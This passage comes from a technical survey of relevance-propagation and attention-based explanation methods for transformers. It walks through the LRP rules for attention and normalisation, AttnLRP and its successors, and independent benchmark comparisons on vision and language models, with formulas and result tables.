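With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, gradient × input passes only about a millionth of the total relevance back through layer normalization. Doubling all the inputs also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays almost the same and the relevance scores nearly cancel. For example, the inputs 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16. The third output is (6 − 3)/2.16, or 1.39, but gradient × input assigns 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07 to the three inputs, which add up to zero rather than 1.39.

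The other is attention. Write $u_{ij}$ for the scores before softmax, and let $\text{Cov}_i$ be the covariance over all tokens, with token $i$'s attention weights as the probabilities. For a head with outputs $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$, the result is

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(u_i, x)^\top\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

The extra term enters twice, once through the queries and once through the keys. It is zero only if the scores are unrelated to what the tokens contain, or if the relation doesn't affect the class score. This is unlikely, because the model computes the scores from the tokens. In the toy image with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and values of 1, 4 and 2, the output for [CLS] is 2.40 and the covariance is −0.14, so the inputs receive only 2.40 − 2 × 0.14 = 2.12 in total.

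### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to compute the explanation as if the attention weights and the standard deviation were fixed numbers. Both operations then become linear, and the basic LRP rule applies. For attention it gives

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}x_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}x_k}\,R(y_i)$$

and for the normalisation of $N$ values

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i(\delta_{ij}-\frac{1}{N})}{\sum_k x_k(\delta_{kj}-\frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j)$$

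where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. In the normalisation example, the three inputs now receive −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to the output of 1.39. In the toy image, [CLS] and the two patches receive 0.09, 0.98 and 1.33, which add up to 2.40.

These rules can be implemented without programming the formulas directly. In the neural network library PyTorch, the command `detach()` causes a quantity to be treated as a constant when gradients are computed. Applying it to the attention weights and the standard deviation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and ordinary gradient × input then produces the explanation. Explaining a film review this way took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input, because there are fewer gradients to compute.

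Ali and colleagues tested the rules on text, on molecules, and on handwritten digits cut into small regions and fed to a two-layer transformer for graphs. They started with an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way, where a higher average is better.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Molecules | Digits |
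|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Raw attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.862 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Generic attention explainability | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| With the attention rule | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| With the normalisation rule | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
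| With both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The normalisation rule accounts for almost all of the improvement. On its own, the attention rule helps slightly on one of these four datasets and has no effect or makes results slightly worse on the others. The digit model is the closest the paper comes to a vision transformer, so the experiments left open how well the rules work on photographs.

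Unlike the Chefer methods, these rules keep negative relevance. Ali and colleagues used this relevance to look for bias in DistilBERT's ratings of film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" raised the rating the most, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the names that lowered it the most.

### Relevance for queries and keys

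Treating the attention weights as constants assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that produced them. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this makes explanations less faithful and leaves part of the attention mechanism unexplained. They keep the normalisation rule but pass relevance through the attention weights as well as the values.

For the product $O = AV$, they divide each contribution equally between the weight and the value:

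$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip})$$

The rule for $V_{jp}$ is the same except that it sums over $i$. In the toy image, half of the 2.40 goes to the values and half to the weights, so the three weights receive 0.045, 0.49 and 0.67. Relevance then has to get from the weights to the scores. For one row of scores $u$ and weights $A$, the softmax rule is

$$R(u_j) = u_j\Big(R(A_j) - A_j\sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

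This gives 0 for [CLS], 0.20 for the first patch and −0.27 for the second. The last figure is negative because the second patch's value of 2 is below the output of 2.40, so paying more attention to that patch would lower the output. The same equal split then divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

However, 1.20 units of relevance entered the softmax step and −0.07 came out. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the rule is gradient × input for that operation and doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this. Softmax still produces equal weights when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They treat that part as a bias, which absorbs the missing relevance.

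Forcing conservation at this step causes a worse problem. Transformer attribution passes relevance through softmax unchanged, which would leave 0.045 units on the [CLS] score of 0, and the next rule would then divide by that 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this with the language model Llama 2 on a passage about Mount Everest, the relevance values reached about $10^{15}$ in size, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4, so they left Transformer attribution out of their comparisons.

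### Noise in vision transformers

With the basic rule in the linear layers, AttnLRP gave clean maps for language models but noisy ones for ViTs. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradients that become erratic in deep networks, and suspect that text is less affected because it consists of discrete units. For ViTs they use the γ-rule, an existing LRP rule that strengthens the contributions that agree with a unit's output. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and the total $z_j$ is positive, then

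$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

If the total is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule that made the maps for different classes alike. The basic rule turned contributions of 6, 3 and −8.9 into 300, 150 and −445. A γ of 0.25 turns them into 16, 8 and −19, which still add up to 5. Achtibat and colleagues used 0.25 for the layer that turns patches into vectors, 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention, and the basic rule inside attention.

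They ran both perturbation tests on 3,200 ImageNet photographs, recording the class score instead of accuracy. The table gives the area between the two curves, so higher is better. ViT-L is a larger model than ViT-B, and the last number in each name is the patch size.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Generic attention explainability | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
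| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, adding the γ-rule to the older rules raises their score by 3.53, while switching to AttnLRP, which also assigns relevance to queries and keys, adds only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues call this difference minimal for standard vision transformers and recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters. They chose the γ settings through perturbation tests and warn that other models may need different ones.

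The AttnLRP paper criticizes the Chefer methods for producing maps with a checkerboard pattern, because they give one value per patch, for showing only positive evidence, and for assigning no relevance to anything in the network beyond the attention weights. All three criticisms are accurate, but the first complicates the comparison. AttnLRP continues through the patch layer to individual pixels, so it can pick out the few most influential pixels within a patch, and part of its lead may come from this finer resolution. On ViT-B-16, removing the most relevant pixels first left an average class score of 1.48 with AttnLRP and 4.01 with generic attention explainability. The gap was smaller when the least relevant pixels were removed first, with scores of 7.67 for AttnLRP and 6.22 for generic attention explainability.

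The third criticism matters most to people who study a model's internal parts. AttnLRP gives every neuron a relevance score. Relevance patching, which finds circuits inside models, also builds on LRP. In the small language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP's scores to find a neuron that helped complete "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store.

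AttnLRP's advantage is larger on some language models. On Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks, AttnLRP ranked a correct answer token first for 96% of questions, compared with 50% for the older rules. The new attention rules alone raised the figure to 70%, and applying the same ideas to Mixtral's gating and routing layers accounted for the rest. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules for models that process images and text.

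Other comparisons are more mixed. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens. AttnLRP did better than the older rules on the smaller Llama 3 model (88% against 69%) and on BERT-base (78% against 69%), but worse on GPT-2 small (71% against 74%). They could not explain why the ranking changed. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), neither set of rules was best for every model either.

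### The share that belongs to position

All these rules overlook the position vectors that a ViT adds to its patches. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, whose authors include Chefer and Wolf, divide the relevance of each input token $z_i$ between patch and position in proportion to their contributions. For a patch vector $E_i$ and a position vector $P_i$, the position receives, entry by entry,

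$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i}\,R(z_i)$$

If the patch contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, then for a relevance of 2, the patch gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, position received 17% of the relevance in the Tiny version, 22% in Small and 9% in Base, so a method that ignores position loses that share of the total.

Many newer models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on that position. Bakish and colleagues split the relevance of each rotated vector equally between the original vector and the rotation. This works only if queries and keys receive relevance, so the method builds on AttnLRP and cannot be used with rules that treat attention weights as constants.

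The perturbation and segmentation tests used DeiT, with maps for the predicted class. Lower is better for positive perturbation, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Model | Method | Negative perturbation | Positive perturbation | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | With position | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Small | With position | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
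| Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| Base | With position | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |

Adding positional relevance helped identify the patches that mattered least to the model's prediction, but had mixed effects on identifying those that mattered most. The reason it helps is not obvious, since masking a patch's pixels leaves its position vector in place. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance reflects the layout of a scene, such as boats being on water, but they did not test this.

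The way they combine the scores may also explain some of the gain. Their final map adds up only the positive relevance of the patches and positions, so it no longer conserves total relevance, which was the motivation for the method. When they tested Llama 2 on film reviews without keeping each layer's positive positional relevance separate, the method did worse than plain AttnLRP on three of four measures.

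### Automating the rules

Programming LRP has been slow work, because each new kind of layer needs its own rule. Arras and colleagues showed that `detach()` also works for AttnLRP. To split relevance equally between two factors $a$ and $b$, one replaces their product with

$$0.5\,ab + [0.5\,ab]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value is unchanged but the gradient is halved, so gradient × input gives each factor half of the relevance. This ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

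*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of to whole layers. PyTorch already records these operations to compute gradients, but it doesn't always keep the values LRP needs. For example, the gradient of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to each term, so PyTorch discards $a$ and $b$. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation, continues backward until it can reconstruct them from another operation, and then fills in the relevance it skipped.

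Lee and Millan Arias's automated method has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. On ViT-B-16, it equalled AttnLRP in a perturbation test on 1,000 images and was faster (9.7 against 6.0 images per second), but used more memory. For this test, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax, as Ali and colleagues do, and set γ to 130 for the patch layer and 0.001 for linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues used very different values, 0.25 and 0.05, so users of the automated method still need to choose settings.

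### Comparison with removing inputs

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the rules by how well they agree with the effect of removing one input at a time. It begins with the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$, which equals 24 at the point (2, 3, 4).

Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3 = 24$. If it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, AttnLRP's equal-split rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then passes 6 to each of its factors, so the inputs receive (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they receive (12, 6, 6). The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should have the same explanation. In both cases, setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24.

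The leave-one-out scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves the output of 24 could match them. Achtibat and colleagues' formula for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, which would be 8 for each input regardless of the order. The inconsistency therefore comes from applying the rule to two factors at a time. You and colleagues suggest passing relevance through larger blocks of the attention mechanism in one step, but they have not developed such a rule.

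To see whether the problem also occurs in a trained network, they removed softmax from attention, which let them calculate it as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The two versions had the same weights and classified the same digits, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The scores' correlations with leave-one-out were only 0.07 and −0.07. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, so this reordering is not possible in a ViT.

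You et al. then compared the two sets of rules on BERT. The removal score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
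| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The older rules agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on short reviews, but there was almost no difference on long ones. To find the source of the disagreement, You and colleagues switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in some layers. This helped most in the middle and later layers. On short reviews, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12, while in early layers AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better. They explain that the softmax rule relies on the local slope, which poorly predicts the effect of removing a token when several scores are large but similar.

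However, leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. On long reviews, its removal score was less than half that of either LRP method. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, and removing one token at a time can miss this repeated evidence. The experiment is good evidence that relevance through softmax does not predict the effect of removing a single token, but weaker evidence that the older rules are more faithful overall. You et al. did not test vision transformers. Some newer methods for these models also hold the attention weights fixed, including *HiLRP* (2026) and, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE.

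### What a conserved total guarantees

When relevance is conserved, readers can add the scores of the patches covering an object and compare the sum with the class score. Conservation also prevents a layer or attention head from gaining or losing influence solely because of the propagation rules.

Relevance scores can rank inputs well without adding up to the model's output, and adding up correctly does not guarantee a correct ranking. In Ali and colleagues' digit experiment, the sums from plain gradient × input were almost the reverse of the model's output scores, tending to be low when the output was high. Yet its ranking scored 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the repaired method. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP conserves the total, but some of its rules give relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output.

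Conservation is most useful for checking the software. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases in a model to zero. Under the older rules, the relevance of the input tokens should then sum exactly to the output score. A mismatch indicates a programming error, but testing whether the relevance went to the right tokens requires changing the input or the model.

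## How the explanations fare in independent tests

The 2021 scores supporting Transformer attribution and generic attention explainability came from the researchers who designed those methods. Other researchers have since tested these methods on other models and images. Many did so in papers that propose a rival method, so their results for their own method deserve caution. Their comparisons among the older methods are more useful because they had less stake in the outcome. But the tests also have flaws, some large enough to reverse a ranking.

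### Filling the gaps in a masked image

A perturbation test has to replace the pixels it removes with something else, so a drop in the score may come from the missing evidence or from the unfamiliar replacement.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how much the choice of fill for deleted pixels can matter. Its main dataset consists of semiconductor wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 grids that mark working chips, faulty chips and background. The models sort these maps into nine patterns. The study applies rollout to a small ViT, and Grad-CAM to two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, and to Swin, a transformer that attends within local windows and shrinks the image in stages. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way, so a lower average is better.

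| Model and explanation | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Product photographs, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Rollout's large lead on wafers disappears when the test blurs pixels instead of setting them to zero. Zero stands for background in wafer maps, so setting pixels to zero removes a faulty chip cleanly. Blurring mixes the chip with its neighbours, and a compact cluster of faults may survive. An explanation that picks out exactly that cluster then gets a poor score.

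The table also compares different models, which could distort the result if some lose confidence faster than others regardless of which pixels are deleted. This was not a serious problem on the wafers, where deleting pixels in random order gave similar scores of 0.480 for the ViT, 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. Compared with these scores, Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the two convolutional networks. On the ViT, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-layer attention 0.367 and rollout 0.211, with the last two averaged over three training runs. This is good evidence that tracing attention through all the layers helped on this model and task.

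The black-box method RISE did better still. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. Its deletion scores were between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four models, so the convolutional networks did depend on identifiable pixels that Grad-CAM missed.

The last column comes from MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs in which models pre-trained on ImageNet had to tell defective items from good ones. Rollout was the worst of the four here. The study suggests that the pre-trained ViT's attention was poorly aligned with the new task, and notes that this ViT was also less accurate than the other models (87% against 92 to 94%, averaged over the two classes). The test may also have contributed, because all 200 test images showed defects and a blank patch on a piece of leather can look like another defect, so confidence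 in "defective" need not fall. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

### Outlines, boxes and cutoffs

On the same photographs, rollout's maps overlapped best with the defects, with an intersection-over-union of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. Rollout covered the defect reasonably well but did not rank the pixels that the classifier depended on. A test of overlap with the defect and a perturbation test can therefore rank the same maps in opposite orders.

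Outline tests are also easy to pass when the object is large and central. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran a pointing game on ImageNet photographs, with a box around the object as the target. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a randomly placed point scored 61%, while Grad-CAM on Swin scored 100%. On average, 51% of the same maps' total fell inside the object's exact outline, against 18% for a random map.

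*HiLRP* includes an even simpler control, a blurred spot fixed in the centre of the image. The spot doesn't depend on the image or the model, yet it beat every real method on average precision and intersection-over-union.

The cutoff that turns a heatmap into a mask also matters. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, cut each map at its mean, as Chefer and colleagues had done. They found an mIoU of 61.0% for Transformer attribution and 39.4% for rollout. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and cut it at 0.5. They found the reverse order, with 20.3% for Transformer attribution and 36.0% for rollout.

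Suppose an image has six patches with scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the object covers the first three. A cutoff at the mean, 0.35, selects exactly the object. A cutoff at 0.5 selects only the first patch, for an intersection-over-union of one third. Su and Luo's figures fit this pattern. The pixels that Transformer attribution selected were 91% on the object but covered only 22% of it. The two papers also used different models and object outlines, but the difference in cutoff probably explains much of the reversal.

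### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. This test needs neither masks nor outlines. A map that explains what the network has learned should change. For some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, the maps stayed much the same and mostly resembled an edge drawing of the photograph. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test.

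The first step of this check, randomising the classifier, can't change the raw attention or rollout heatmaps of a ViT, because attention weights don't depend on the classifier. Randomising the attention layers does change these maps, so they reflect part of what the model has learned, but not how it turns the final vector into a class.

Both Chefer methods use the gradient of the class score, so their maps can respond when the classifier changes. *HiLRP* reports that its own maps passed a randomisation check. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, which can be true even of a badly wrong map.

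Comparing maps across images is a related check. On the wafers, the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 had nearly the same bright spot in the upper left corner for all nine patterns. The maps looked more varied than they were when laid over the wafer images, because the wafer patterns showed through.

### Whether the sign is right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, pointed out that the usual tests check how much a token matters but not in which direction. Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest explanation score in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$:

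$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

A positive score should go with a positive $\Delta C$, because removing supporting evidence lowers confidence. If the signs disagree, that counts as a violation. To depend less on one kind of masking, Liu and colleagues averaged over three: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

The tests covered nine methods on eight architectures and six tasks, from sentiment analysis to visual question answering. Every method had violations. Raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length were the worst, with violation rates of about 40% on LXMERT. Neither can give a negative score, so in a restaurant review that the model rated as negative, both gave "good service" the same sign as "horrible garbage".

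The next table isolates the effect of the sign by comparing the share of violations when attention weights are used alone and when they are combined with different parts of their gradients.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

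Dropping the gradient's sign raises violations on VQA from 6% to 25%, so the sign accounts for much of the gradient's benefit. For example, if one token has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of −1, and another has 0.4 and +1, the products are −0.6 and 0.4. These correctly show that the first token has the strongest influence and is evidence against the answer. With absolute values, the first token scores 0.6 and looks like the best support.

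The Chefer methods set negative products to zero, which would leave 0 and 0.4. This ranks the correct token first, and generic attention explainability did do best among the methods designed for transformers. But the first token, the strongest influence on the answer, looks irrelevant. This matters most when someone wants to know why a model nearly chose another answer or why its confidence was low.

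The violation test examines only one token per input, and its chance level depends on how many tokens support the prediction, but it catches errors that the usual tests miss. Liu and colleagues compared inputs with and without violations and found that four standard measures gave them almost the same scores. Those measures use many tokens, so an error in the top token has little effect. In further experiments on text classifiers, Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers.

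Only two of their models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers, and neither is a plain image classifier. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) have since applied the test to ViTs in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, but the method they propose still starts from absolute values of gradients and activations.

### Repeating the 2021 comparison

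Wu and colleagues reran most of the 2021 methods on DeiT. The first four columns give the area under the accuracy curve on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Higher is better for negative perturbation, and lower is better for positive. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet, negative | ImageNet, positive | CIFAR-10, negative | CIFAR-10, positive | ImageNet outlines, mIoU |
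|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 48.70 | 25.44 | 58.46 | 47.17 | 36.36 |
| Rollout | 43.23 | 32.34 | 64.88 | 42.89 | 39.43 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 33.24 | 34.35 | 44.92 | 49.15 | 36.23 |
| Transformer attribution | 57.48 | 19.00 | 67.65 | 43.64 | 61.02 |
| Generic attention explainability | 57.53 | 15.88 | 71.67 | 37.77 | 61.56 |
| TokenTM (their method) | 58.12 | 15.75 | 74.90 | 37.14 | 64.22 |

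The top of the 2021 ranking holds up well on ImageNet. Transformer attribution leads rollout by 14 points on negative perturbation, far more than the one point Chefer and colleagues measured on ViT-Base. Generic attention explainability is at least as good as Transformer attribution in every column, which supports the decision to drop LRP. The order of the lower-ranked methods changes with the dataset. Rollout loses to raw attention on ImageNet but beats it on CIFAR-10, where it also slightly beats Transformer attribution on positive perturbation.

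With Ali and colleagues' rules, accuracy on ImageNet falls almost equally fast whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so the ranking carries little information. This is hard to reconcile with Achtibat and colleagues' earlier finding that the same rules were about as good as generic attention explainability on a standard ViT. Differences in the software, or in how each group turned signed pixel scores into a ranking, might explain the discrepancy.

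TokenTM, like Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, combines attention weights with the vectors they multiply. Let $e_j$ be a token's vector as it enters a block and $\tilde e_j$ the vector after the value and merging matrices. TokenTM multiplies the token's attention weight by

$$w_j = \frac{\lVert\tilde e_j\rVert}{\lVert e_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{\exp(\cos(e_j,\tilde e_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(e_k,\tilde e_k))}$$

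The method gives a token more weight if the block lengthens its vector or keeps its direction. It also applies this factor to the feed-forward networks, then weights by gradients and multiplies across layers as the Chefer methods do.

The paper's own ablation suggests that the new factor, lengths and directions, contributes little. On ViT-Base, combining the layers without it raised mIoU from 33.4% to 58.3%, and adding it brought mIoU to 60.3%. The same two steps raised the negative perturbation score from 44.9 to 55.3 and then to 55.4. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining layers, which the older methods already do.

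An overlapping team published a second paper in 2024, *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues), about the tests themselves. Their measure compares pairs of pixel groups to check whether the higher-scoring group also affects the prediction more. They found that existing measures did not reliably separate established methods from random scores, and that using gradients and aggregating over layers each made attention-based explanations more faithful.

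Model size makes the comparison less clear. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) ran a deletion test, in which lower scores are better, on 800 ImageNet photographs with four sizes of ViT. Their method, DAP, multiplies each entry of rollout's matrices by the Grad-CAM scores of the two tokens involved.

| Method | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
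|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.187 | 0.327 | 0.397 | 0.564 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.162 | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.609 |
| DAP | 0.200 | 0.209 | 0.249 | 0.398 |

Chefer and colleagues' method does better than rollout on the three smaller models but worse on the largest, and an insertion test on the same photographs gives the same reversal. Wu and colleagues found no such reversal on ViT-Large, where Transformer attribution scored 0.716 and rollout 0.689 on a perturbation measure for which higher is better. Results for ViT-Base therefore may not carry over to a larger model.

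Jo and colleagues also compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up. On their scale, 0 means that the two maps rank the patches identically. Rollout scored 0.000 because it produces the same map for every class. On ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method scored 0.027, compared with 0.259 for DAP. The low score is not necessarily a fault, because the runner-up is often a close relative of the predicted class, such as another breed of dog, and similar maps may then be right. Photographs with two different animals are a fairer test of class-specificity.

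### Keeping the negative evidence

Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, keeps the negative values that most of its predecessors discard. For each patch, it multiplies the value vector by the gradient at [CLS], weights the result by a softened version of the attention, and sums over the heads and the last eight of twelve blocks. According to Cui and Fan's derivation, BiCAM is close to generic attention explainability without its clipping or its multiplication across layers.

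In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as evidence for that label and the zebra as evidence against it. The map for "zebra" reverses the two.

Su and Luo zeroed out the 196 patches of ViT-Base one by one, both from most to least important and in reverse, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, Transformer attribution (which they label LRP) 0.340 and rollout 0.269. BiCAM only narrowly beat the best competitor, AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients and scored 0.369. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, and BiCAM's advantage came from ranking the least important ones.

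The outline scores are hard to interpret for signed maps. BiCAM had the highest intersection-over-union on ImageNet, at 54.2%, but its masks covered 93% of the object with a precision of only 59%. Rescaling signed maps to 0–1 may be partly responsible. If the scores run from −3 to 1, a neutral patch with a score of 0 is rescaled to 0.75, which is above the cutoff, so it counts as part of the object.

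The choice of settings also involved a trade-off. On the VOC photographs, using all twelve blocks gave better faithfulness than using eight (0.475 against 0.463) but much worse overlap with the outlines (28.4% against 37.0%). Softening the attention further had the same two effects. Su and Luo chose the settings with the better overlap, so someone who mainly wants to know which parts of the image the model used might choose differently.

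### Beyond the plain ViT

Many newer image transformers have no [CLS] token, attend within windows, or replace softmax with an operation that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks, from the convolutional ResNet-50 to EfficientViT, whose attention does not use softmax. In the pointing game, the methods' rankings varied considerably between networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

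Grad-CAM shows the problem most clearly. It hit the object's box 93% of the time on ViT-B/16 but only 55% on the larger EfficientViT, less often than a random point would. HiLRP attributes this to the network's lack of a final feature map. Nishankar and colleagues found that the network does have one, a 7 × 7 grid, but that its values vary much less from place to place than Swin's. Their explanation is more convincing because it is based on a measurement.

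Rollout could run only on ViT-B/16, where it scored 64%, barely above the 61% for a random point. It was also the most stable method on that model when the researchers disturbed the image slightly, with a sensitivity of 0.09 against 0.93 for AttnLRP and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But its map was nearly uniform, one of the flattest in the study, so it could not change much.

Both papers also used a popular measure called Faithfulness Correlation, which blanks random sets of pixels and correlates their total score with the drop in the model's output. No method stood out, with averages between −0.072 and 0.085. HiLRP concludes that modern networks are too robust to masking for the measure to work. A simpler reason may be that the benchmark blanked only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and ran only 20 trials per image. With 20 trials, a correlation varies by about 0.23 by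 chance alone, almost exactly the spread that Nishankar and colleagues observed. Larger patches and more trials might give a clearer result.

HiLRP compares more widely, testing 14 methods on ten architectures, and concludes that no earlier method works reliably on all of them. It should not count as a second, independent confirmation, because Nishankar led both papers and most of the pointing scores they share agree to two decimals. The scores agree even though HiLRP gives a sample of 100 images for its full comparison and the benchmark gives 1,000. Neither paper lists Transformer attribution or generic attention explainability by name, but HiLRP includes a method labelled "attention-grad", which beat rollout on ViT-Base (74% against 64%) and on DeiT-Base (86% against 48%).

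HiLRP adds relevance rules for these newer designs, one for each of four types of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement of tokens. When AttnLRP was applied to five such networks without rules for the extra layers, the total relevance fell to zero on four and grew to three times the class score on the fifth, Swin. HiLRP kept between 13% and 77% of the score at the pixels, which is still far from exact conservation. The broken AttnLRP maps still hit the object's box 80 to 98% of the time, so a pointing game would not have revealed the fault. On the plain ViT-Base, HiLRP hit the box 70% of the time, compared with 78% for AttnLRP and 93% for Grad-CAM.

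### What to check before trusting a map

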